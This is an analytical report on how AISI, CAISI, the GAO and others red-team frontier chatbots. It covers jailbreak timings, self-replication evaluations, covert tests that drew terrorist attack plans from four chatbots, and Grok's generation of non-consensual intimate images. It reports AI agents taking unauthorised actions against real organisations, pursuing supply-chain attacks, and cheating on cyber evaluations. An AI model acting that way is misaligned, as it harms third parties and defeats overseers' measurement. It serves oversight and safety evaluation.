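Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test unreleased models that developers supply voluntarily, much as METR works at Anthropic by invitation. AISI argued in October 2024 that government evaluators are better placed than private ones to bring national security information into their tests.

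AISI has tested models since November 2023. The Biden administration set up CAISI as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it. In 2026 its new director was pushed out after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), but its testing continued under his successor.

### What the agreements provide

The American institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover tests before and after release and allow work in classified settings. Experts from other government agencies can take part and give feedback.

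Developers often remove some or all safeguards from the models they give to CAISI. These versions let testers evaluate capabilities and help them judge jailbreaks, because they can compare a jailbroken answer with the one an unrestricted model gives.

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic gave the US and UK institutes, CAISI and AISI, much more than their models, and far more than private testers ordinarily see. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI received prototype safeguards, the company's internal rules on biological misuse, and the private reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI also switched off selected protections so that AISI could test the others separately. Anthropic supplied records of known weaknesses and let testers see its filters' scores during testing, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and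 UK AISI* (2025).

CAISI's announcement sets no minimum time for a test. AISI worked on OpenAI's biological safeguards from May to August 2025, with meetings about once a week. Anthropic kept daily contact with the institutes during critical phases. President Trump's June 2026 order created a voluntary 30-day review window but gave the government no power to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

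### What the institutes test

Much of the institutes' work is capability evaluation, and their red-teaming in the narrower sense mostly tests safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is the fullest account, covering more than 30 systems tested over two years.

In biology and chemistry, AISI asks models hundreds of open-ended questions, has them write laboratory instructions and measures how much they help people. Non-experts who used frontier models to write instructions for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible set, compared with people who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probability, so if 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, this ratio would mean about 54 per cent in the AI group.

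In cybersecurity, AISI gives models short hacking puzzles and longer attacks on mock company networks. In late 2023 the best models completed less than 9 per cent of apprentice-level tasks, and two years later they completed half. Most models still failed to complete the attacks on mock networks in 2025. AISI reported that by early May 2026 two models had completed a whole simulated attack on one of the networks.

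AISI also tests skills that a model would need to escape human control. Between early 2023 and summer 2025, the best success rate on 11 tasks related to self-replication rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent. The tasks include obtaining computing power and copying a model onto it. They are simplified, and models did worst at the later steps, so a high score does not mean that a model could spread across the real internet.

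Government tests have some of the same weaknesses as private ones, including the risk of accidents. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that cheats can score well without having the skill being tested. In an accident like Irregular's, AI agents in a routine AISI cyber test took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why one of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install). It also published an incident report and tightened the security of its tests.

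### From findings to fixes

In 2024, AISI and its American counterpart published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 19 November, and OpenAI's o1, on 18 December. By 2025, both companies were working with the institutes continuously.

In May 2025 AISI began looking for universal jailbreaks that could get around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The safeguards were intended for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again.

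AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by changing how it enforced its rules or retraining its filters. Testing the whole product was especially useful because AISI found configuration faults that let harmful material through without triggering any check.

According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end. AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but developing one required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI had disabled account bans for the testers, but an ordinary attacker who set off as many warnings would probably be banned before finishing.

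CAISI examined the security of ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. Early access helped it learn how the system worked, but it attacked the version OpenAI had released. It found two flaws that it first thought were useless to an attacker, but after further analysis it built an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let an outsider control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, probably because they were partly conventional software flaws, but customers had been using the vulnerable version until then.

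Both institutes tested several early versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that the company also used in its bounties. They found weaknesses before and after release on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of blocking that one attack. Restructuring takes much more work than a patch, so this is good evidence that the company took the finding seriously.

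The companies published these accounts themselves, on the same day in September 2025. Neither company mentions a finding that it decided not to fix. There may have been none, but a company writing about its own safeguards had little reason to include one. AISI's short statement, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, welcomes the two accounts and refers readers to them.

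### Ten minutes, then seven hours

By the time of the *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, but some jailbreaks had become much harder to find. AISI compared the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the older model's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat the newer one's, roughly a 40-fold increase.

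This is encouraging, but it compares only two models. The expert used a publicly known weakness to beat the older one but had to invent a new jailbreak for the newer one. The 40-fold figure therefore depends partly on what others had already published.

Seven hours is also only one working day for an expert. AISI expects a novice to need far longer, but a well-funded group could hire an expert.

Progress has also been uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies put the effort needed to jailbreak a model at about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to defeat than closed ones. AISI attributes most of these differences to how much work developers put into their defences. It found that models' general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in their resistance to attacks from one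 of Gray Swan's contests.

The number of hours an expert needs to break a safeguard may become a less useful measure of its strength. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can do much of the searching, an attacker may need mainly computing time to get past a safeguard that would take an expert a day to break.

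### What the institutes publish

AISI publishes some findings about named models, including unfavourable ones. On 28 September 2026 it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. But it did not name the two models in its 10-minute and seven-hour comparison, and it states that the *Frontier AI Trends Report* is not meant to compare developers. It also withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks to prevent misuse.

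Secrecy about dangerous tasks is easy to defend, but withholding the models' names is harder to justify, since a hospital or bank choosing a model would like to know which one testers broke in 10 minutes. Like Irregular, however, AISI has an incentive to be discreet, because a developer that expects public embarrassment may stop sending models.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It announced the total without giving the results.

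Even published results can be hard to compare. Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the lack of a common standard between AISI and CAISI. A shared standard would make it easier to rank models, but it would also give developers a fixed target, and two institutes using different tests are more likely to find different faults.

### Testing Chinese models without the developer

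CAISI is much more forthcoming about Chinese models. It doesn't need an agreement to test an open-weight model, because anyone can download one.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes tests that CAISI staff ran on a downloaded copy of the Chinese developer's model, using their own cloud servers. They checked their setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores, then measured the model's abilities, resistance to hijacking and safeguards. They judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

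GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests. But when CAISI gave it 10 tasks that involved building working attacks on software, without the malicious wording, it refused none. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. CAISI notes that these results measure only how easily a user can get help through prompts. People who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals.

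AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026 and planned to make the weights public by 27 July. The institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before that deadline.

One of the institutes' two tests was a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 per cent on the same benchmark two weeks earlier, so small differences deserve little weight. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, which is the most serious result. The strongest models did this on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

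The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which the institutes estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the strongest American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, so the average number of steps is more informative. A real company would usually be harder to attack, because the simulated network had no defenders and setting off an alarm carried no penalty.

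Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The institutes called their findings preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run.

Developers cannot refuse to have open-weight models tested this way, and other researchers with enough computing power can repeat the tests. But developers have little chance to fix any problems the tests find. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after release, when people already had copies that Z.ai could not recall. The Kimi K3 assessment did give Moonshot a few days to reconsider before publishing the weights.

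These tests are mainly useful as a warning to everyone else. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A company that learns what closed models can do now therefore has roughly four to seven months to prepare before similar abilities become freely available.

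Even these comparisons depend partly on voluntary access. To compare the models' full abilities, the institutes tested American closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, which requires the developer's cooperation.

### The dispute over who tests first

On 24 September 2026, Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director.

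A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. The official said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". That may have been true of the most recent models, but it is hard to reconcile with the joint tests of 2024 and AISI's months of work on GPT-5.

Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI to Bloomberg. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, and said it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), Kelly linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September.

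Mythos 5.1 was probably the more serious loss. Anthropic offered it only to a set of American organisations, so AISI could not test it as a customer after launch. If a model is released publicly, AISI can still look for faults after launch even if it could not do so before.

In 2026, a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to revoke access to two of its models, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The administration then asked OpenAI to restrict a launch. The request was not an order, but the earlier directive gave companies reason to take it seriously. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement.

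On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the White House had reversed the request (cited in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that AISI would keep its early access and said he was "very confident" that it could test the latest models. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

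The fixes of 2025 show that voluntary access can be very valuable while it lasts. It can still be valuable if AISI tests after American agencies, but AISI would have less time. If a developer had a model ready 30 days before launch and American agencies used the first 25, AISI could run its standard capability tests in the remaining five days, but it could hardly repeat the rounds of attack and repair that took three months at OpenAI. Continuous work on safeguards is less affected by such delays, because much of what testers learn about one version applies to the next.

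Britain hosts a leading testing institute, AISI, but its position is weak because the companies AISI most needs to test are American. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would give AISI little power over a model like Mythos 5.1, which its developer offered only to organisations in the United States.

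## The US audit office's covert tests of four chatbots

AISI and CAISI need a developer's help to test a closed model before release, but anyone with an account can test it afterwards. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok this way. Its investigators got all four to plan terrorist attacks. GAO published the results in *Artificial Intelligence* on 18 November 2026.

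### How GAO set up the tests

Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked GAO to describe how people could misuse commercial AI tools in ways that worsen threats to national security and the economy, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO usually reviews the work of government, so attacking private companies' products was unusual. It had used this method before, though. GAO's *Investigative Operations* (2007) describes "red team" operations in which investigators tested federal agencies' security without warning them. In its 2024 assessment of generative AI, GAO had relayed developers' own statements about their red-teaming and monitoring.

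The audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026. After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It picked the four platforms because usage statistics showed they were the most popular in April 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). Choosing by popularity makes sense for an office concerned with public risk, but it leaves out the open-weight models that a careful criminal might prefer.

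GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario, which kept it from deliberately giving one company the easier scenario, and labeled the platforms A to D. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that investigators ran the test once per platform. The letters hide which platform produced which plan, but they give the companies limited protection because readers know that all four platforms failed. A school or a bank might like to know which one did worst, but a single run per platform would be a poor basis for a ranking.

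### What the investigators got

In less than 12 hours, each platform produced detailed information that could help someone carry out an attack, including targets and methods. In every case the prompts set off safeguards. The platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past these defences with what GAO calls common techniques. GAO withheld the prompts and the most dangerous details from the public report.

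To judge whether the plans were feasible, GAO did its own research, carried out surveillance and interviewed experts, including a bomb squad commander at a big-city fire department. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, said the experts had confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an effect.

The plans also contained mistakes. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that investigators who visited the sites found that one plan had roads in the wrong place and another left out an obstacle. "Feasible" here means that knowledgeable people thought the core of the plan would work, not that someone could have followed it as written.

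GAO concluded that if its investigators had been malicious and had carried out the plans, they "could have caused grave harm to the security and economy of the country". To carry them out, an attacker would still have to obtain materials, build something that works and avoid arrest, and GAO tested none of this. According to ABC News, Anthropic disclosed in September that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. But ABC News also reported that, according to the authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings, which require much less technical skill.

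Walsh also described a disagreement with one of the companies about how to count the results. When GAO discussed more than 300 of its prompts with the company, the company's representatives said that about a third had drawn benign answers, a third refusals and a third redirections towards something less harmful. "That's almost showing off their safeguards, right?" Walsh told GAO's interviewer, FedScoop reports. He added that the investigators had still got the information they wanted.

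Both counts could be accurate. The safeguards refused or redirected two-thirds of the prompts, but the attack still succeeded, which is what matters to an attacker. However, the company's three categories do not include harmful answers. Either the thirds were approximate, or the company and GAO disagreed about which answers were benign.

### How strong the evidence is

GAO's summary gives no attack success rate, and one run per platform is too few to estimate one. GAO could have recorded a success on a platform where a 12-hour effort works only one time in five. The four results together are more informative. If every platform had the same success rate of 47 per cent, all four efforts would succeed only about 5 per cent of the time, so the typical rate is probably higher than 47 per cent. The results are decent evidence that a determined team can often succeed against popular chatbots, but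 very weak evidence about Claude or Grok in particular.

The design also tests each platform on only one scenario. If platform A had resisted longer than platform C, nobody could have told whether A had better safeguards or bombs were a harder subject. Testing each platform five times on each scenario would have meant 40 runs instead of four. At up to 12 hours a run, that is at most 480 hours, far less than the thousands of hours entrants spent on Anthropic's first invited bounty.

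A more serious gap is that GAO's summary does not establish how much the chatbots helped. GAO acknowledges that the information "wasn't new" and says the danger lies in speed, because the platforms assembled it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. But the summary gives no source for "weeks or months" and mentions no comparison group that attempted the same task with an ordinary search engine. AISI included such a group when it studied instructions for recovering a virus, so it could estimate how much the models had helped.

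GAO could have done something similar fairly cheaply by asking a second team to plan the same attacks using only web search, then giving both sets of plans to the bomb squad commander without saying which was which. If he had rated them about equally and the second team had taken three days, the chatbots' main benefit would have been saving time. If the second team had produced nothing usable, the finding would have been far more alarming.

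GAO warns that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Its staff had consulted experts before they started and had a good idea of what a feasible plan should contain. A novice might not notice that an instruction was wrong, or might give up after the first suspended account. FedScoop reports that Hassan said any terrorist could get a "concrete playbook" for a deadly attack from a chatbot in under 12 hours, which is a stronger claim than the tests support.

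GAO publicly released its findings about seven months after the tests. OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra the day before the release, and Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The findings therefore describe products that many customers no longer use, and it is unclear whether the newer ones would do better. AISI's experience suggests that they might take longer to break, at least on subjects that developers have given special attention.

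### The companies' replies

In statements included in GAO's report, all four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged "the work that remains". SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to make each release safer.

Anthropic gave the most substantial reply. It accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system and said it took the finding seriously, but could not verify GAO's results, Mascaro reports. It also disputed the comparison between models. That objection is sound because GAO ran each model only once and used two different scenarios, though it had avoided ranking the companies by name.

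The complaint about verification is harder to assess. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request, and one company knew enough about the prompts to sort them into thirds. Anthropic may have received less detail, or it may have meant that it could not confirm the experts' judgement that the plans would work. Outsiders can verify less than any of the companies, since they have neither the prompts nor the names of the models. GAO had good reason to withhold the prompts, but as a result no independent researcher can check the companies' claims of improvement by repeating the tests on the new versions.

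### What secrecy adds and what it costs

A covert test of a released product measures what a criminal would face, because every safeguard is switched on, including the account bans that OpenAI lifted for AISI in 2025. Those bans would probably have stopped an ordinary attacker who worked as AISI did, but GAO's investigators set off safeguards on every platform and still finished. The two results are compatible because GAO's investigators were not asking about biological weapons, which developers guard against more closely. Still, GAO's experience is a reason not to rely too heavily on account bans when an invited test has left them out.

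When a test is secret, the developer also cannot choose the tester, prepare for the test or decline to take part. GAO had no contract with the four companies, so it was not bound by a non-disclosure agreement, as members of OpenAI's red-teaming network are. Few other outsiders could run covert tests safely. A university researcher, for example, might be questioned by the police for asking a chatbot for bomb-making plans.

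Invited testers can learn much more about why safeguards fail. They can switch off one safeguard to examine another, read a model's private reasoning, and find out which filter let an answer through. AISI found configuration faults in OpenAI's product this way. GAO had only a customer's view, so it could see that the safeguards had failed but could not tell whether a filter had missed the request or the company had never built one for that subject. It also could not see whether a company had flagged the conversations for staff to read or referred them to the police. OpenAI said in October that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, Bot Mutiny reports. If a chatbot helps a terrorist plan an attack but a referral brings the police to his door, the safeguards have not clearly failed. A test that looks only at the chatbot's answers would still count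 this as a failure.

An invited tester can also find a fault before any customer encounters it, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. A covert test of a released product finds faults that criminals may already be using, so it matters how quickly the tester tells the company. GAO (2007) describes a "corrective action briefing" that the office held with each agency after a covert operation to reveal the test, share the results and suggest remedies if necessary. GAO interviewed officials from all four chatbot companies, but its summary does not show how soon after the tests the companies learned enough to start on a fix.

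### Whether the developers' red-teaming failed

According to FedScoop, Walsh said the results were evidence that AI companies do not fully control their products. If he meant that developers cannot guarantee what their models will say, he was right, and few developers would disagree. Anthropic told GAO that it designs its safeguards "on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated". AISI had already found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, so failures in these four chatbots were to be expected.

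An expected result is weak evidence of which developers test well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 12-hour effort beats a carefully red-teamed product 80 per cent of the time and a carelessly red-teamed one 99 per cent of the time. Four careful companies would then all fail in about 41 per cent of such exercises, and four careless ones in about 96 per cent. GAO's result would be a little more than twice as likely if the companies were careless, so someone who began undecided should move only modestly towards that view.

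The companies should be more worried that common techniques were enough to get past the safeguards. A new attack would have shown only that no safeguard is perfect, but a developer's red team should have tried the common techniques before release. Either the red team missed the weaknesses, which would be a failure of testing, or it found them and the company released the product anyway.

The second possibility seems more likely, and it isn't necessarily scandalous. Developers have put their strongest defences where they think the worst harm lies, which is why AISI needed hours to break safeguards against biological misuse but only minutes for other harmful content. Conventional bombs kill fewer people than a pandemic would, and a filter strict enough to block every question about explosives or substations would also block mining engineers and people who repair power lines. Walsh himself said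 that the technology can't currently work out the motive behind a question. But a company that has accepted this trade-off should say so publicly, and say how much risk it has accepted. Google's answer, "We continue to improve our models", doesn't disclose either.

Hassan may be able to get a better answer. She is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee when the new Congress begins in January 2027, and has announced that one of her first hearings will cover AI risks and ways to improve safety. That hearing could inform the debate over whether to make testing compulsory. GAO has accepted a separate request from Representative August Pfluger to review AI-enabled terrorism, but told MeriTalk that the work had to wait until staff were free.

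The senators could most usefully ask each company for its own red-team record from before spring 2026. If the record shows that testers had already broken the safeguards on bombs and the grid, the company needs to explain why it thought the product was fit to release. If it shows no such attempt, the company's testing was too narrow and missed weaknesses that GAO found in under 12 hours.

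## Uneven testing across developers: Grok and open-weight models

OpenAI and Anthropic invite outsiders to attack their models and publish much of what they find, but this doesn't protect people from another company's model. Grok is a discouraging case for anyone who expects other developers to follow their example. Its developer, Elon Musk's company xAI (which now also calls itself SpaceXAI), builds frontier models and has published a safety policy, so it had the means to test well and had said it would.

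### Grok 4 and its late model card

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported for *Fortune*. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, more than a month after the release. That is the date of its last update, so an earlier version may have existed. Even so, customers spent some time using one of the most capable models available with no public account of how xAI had tested it.

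xAI had promised to share its test results in its safety framework, a published policy on how a company will identify and limit catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, add that a draft of the framework had set specific limits on what a model could be able to do. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits on cyber tests, and the final version, published in August, left them out. A company can have good reasons to drop a limit, for example because it set the limit too low. But unless it explains the change, outsiders can't rule out that it moved the line because a product had crossed it.

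The final framework did set a limit on dishonesty, of 50 per cent on MASK, a benchmark of how often a model lies under pressure. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, reports that the week after publishing the framework, xAI announced a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9 per cent. xAI argued that this model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous fields and that few people would use it as a general assistant. Those are sensible points about one model, but a limit doesn't constrain a company much if it can explain away a breach in the release document.

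xAI's documentation has since improved. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 17 November, when the model was new, and covers its potential for abuse, its worrying tendencies and its dangerous capabilities. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a test of several thousand forbidden requests in six languages, including Arabic and Russian, with a separate model judging whether Grok refused. xAI also ran AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, and had Grok generate attacks for use in its own training. In May 2026 the company agreed to let CAISI test its models.

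Testing in six languages is a strength, because safeguards that work in English can fail in other languages. But the refusal test uses single requests with no follow-up, and xAI ran AgentHarm without jailbreaks. Both are benchmarks, and they measure how Grok responds to someone who doesn't try again after a refusal.

### The images of January 2026

Around the end of 2025, users of Musk's social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that users needed only a picture and a few words, and that some of the victims were children. She puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly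 reports that 53 per cent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. Minimal attire presumably includes swimwear, so the 53 per cent figure doesn't measure how many images were illegal.

Red-teaming can easily miss rare failures, but a tester with one photograph should have found this one within minutes. Probably either nobody at xAI looked for it, or people there knew about it and did not think it serious enough to hold back the tool.

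The refusal and agent tests in xAI's cards would not have caught it, because neither involves editing photographs. The cards mostly cover language models. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, for example, describes a model that can interpret pictures but works mainly in text. xAI may have tested its image tools privately.

Its safety framework also had a different focus. In the August version, according to Stelling and colleagues, xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Thousands of degrading pictures would not come near that threshold. xAI (2025) last updated the framework on 30 December to comply with a Californian law, in the same week AI Forensics was sampling the images. The update still dealt with "significant risks, including catastrophic risks". A company could fully comply with a policy like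 this without ever testing whether its product digitally undresses people.

### What X and the regulators did

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. By 15 January X had announced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) called this "a welcome development" but kept the case open. According to the law firm RPC's summary, *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*, X also blocked such images in places where they are illegal and limited the Grok account's image tools to paying subscribers.

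X acted quickly, within ten days of hearing from Ofcom, but its measures were weaker than they sound. Charging for a tool makes its users easier to trace but does not change what the tool will produce, and a location-based block does not protect a victim whose abuser lives outside the blocked area. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Grok was still making sexualised images of people, even when users said the subjects had not consented.

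When the images appeared, X already had duties under the Online Safety Act to protect users from illegal content, in force since March 2025, and children from harmful content, in force since July 2025, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*. The case concerns X as a platform, not xAI, the developer that could have tested the model before release. In February, Ofcom (2026) also set out limits on the Act's coverage of AI chatbots.

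On 14 October 2026, nine months into its investigation of X, Ofcom announced that it was moving on to decide whether X had broken the law. It had found that some users who had not verified their age could still see pornography. X changed its systems in response, and Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints, as Digital Policy Alert records.

Britain's Information Commissioner also opened an inquiry, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, and the European Commission is investigating under the EU's Digital Services Act. As an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in December 2026, Vergnolle asked whether Europe needed more rules or better enforcement of existing ones. The British case is a reason to take the need for enforcement seriously, since X's duties had been in force for months and did not prevent the images.

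### When a successful test is a crime

Making an image of child sexual abuse is a crime in Britain, so a red-team tester who succeeds in getting an image generator to produce one has made an illegal image. Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* that developers therefore can't identify when their safeguards fail or verify that a fix has worked.

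Testers can lawfully do part of this work. They could disconnect the image generator, send forbidden requests to the prompt filter, and count how many it blocks. But this tests only one component, and some of the faults AISI found in OpenAI's safeguards lay in how the company had configured the whole product.

The law also excuses less of the Grok case than it might seem to. An adult employee could have uploaded their own photograph and asked Grok to undress them. That test would have exposed the fault that harmed so many women and given xAI a strong reason to worry about pictures of children.

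The British government proposed a change to the law in November 2025, before the Grok images appeared. Its press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, said ministers would be able to authorise testers such as AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), a minister promised "rigorous oversight" and said Parliament would have to approve the detailed regulations.

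The proposal became section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. It lets the government create a legal defence for authorised people who test whether a technology can produce prohibited material. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, make it an offence to break them, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The power originally covered only child abuse material, but Hanson extended it to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The defence could therefore cover tests for most of what Grok's users generated.

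The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), and section 111 came into force on 29 June. However, the section only lets ministers make regulations. A tester has no defence until Parliament has approved the regulations and the government has authorised that tester. Even then, the section would not require any developer to run a test, nor would it stop a developer from banning an authorised outsider's account.

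### What companies promise

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit, provide the most systematic comparison of developers' safety commitments. They scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting what a competitor has already promised.

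The table shows the scores of seven of the companies. "Treating risks" covers safeguards, security and monitoring.

| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Treating risks | External audit and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 41% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 38% | 50% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 24% | 90% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 20% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 27% | 10% |
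| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 28% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 5% | 10% |

xAI did better in places than its overall score suggests. It came second of the 12 for describing how a catastrophe might unfold, and its five-step account of how someone could use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon was the best in the industry. But it came last for treating risks, partly because it gave no details of its security measures.

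All 12 companies scored poorly on red-teaming. None scored above 10 per cent for open-ended red-teaming to find new kinds of risk, which is the type of testing most likely to have turned up something like the Grok images. Only OpenAI and G42 described having outsiders verify their safeguards against misuse, and both reserved the right not to. No company set a measurable target, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. All scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish.

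These scores measure promises, and practice can be better or worse. xAI promised to share results and then released Grok 4 without a card. Anthropic had not promised to leave evaluators' findings alone, but it did not use its veto over METR's critical October review. Stelling and colleagues also disclose a conflict of interest: SaferAI helped G42, an Abu Dhabi company, write the framework that came third.

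Broader indexes rank developers differently. AI Lab Watch, which covers safety practices beyond the frameworks, gives Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which uses 33 indicators in six areas, also places Google DeepMind above Meta. Both indexes give weight to factors such as published research and model cards. A gap of a few points in any of these rankings therefore means little, but one as large as that between Anthropic and xAI deserves some attention.

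Some companies are missing from the comparison because they had published nothing to score. Six developers, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.2, promised a framework at an international summit in Seoul in 2024 but had not produced one. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither made the promise nor published a framework. The median of 18 per cent therefore covers only the more forthcoming developers.

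### Models whose safeguards users can remove

Mistral, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba all release open-weight models. Red-teaming does less to make these safe, because users can remove the safeguards that it tests. To learn what a determined user could get from a model, testers also have to remove its refusals and measure what it can do. This testing is most useful before release, while the developer can still hold the model back.

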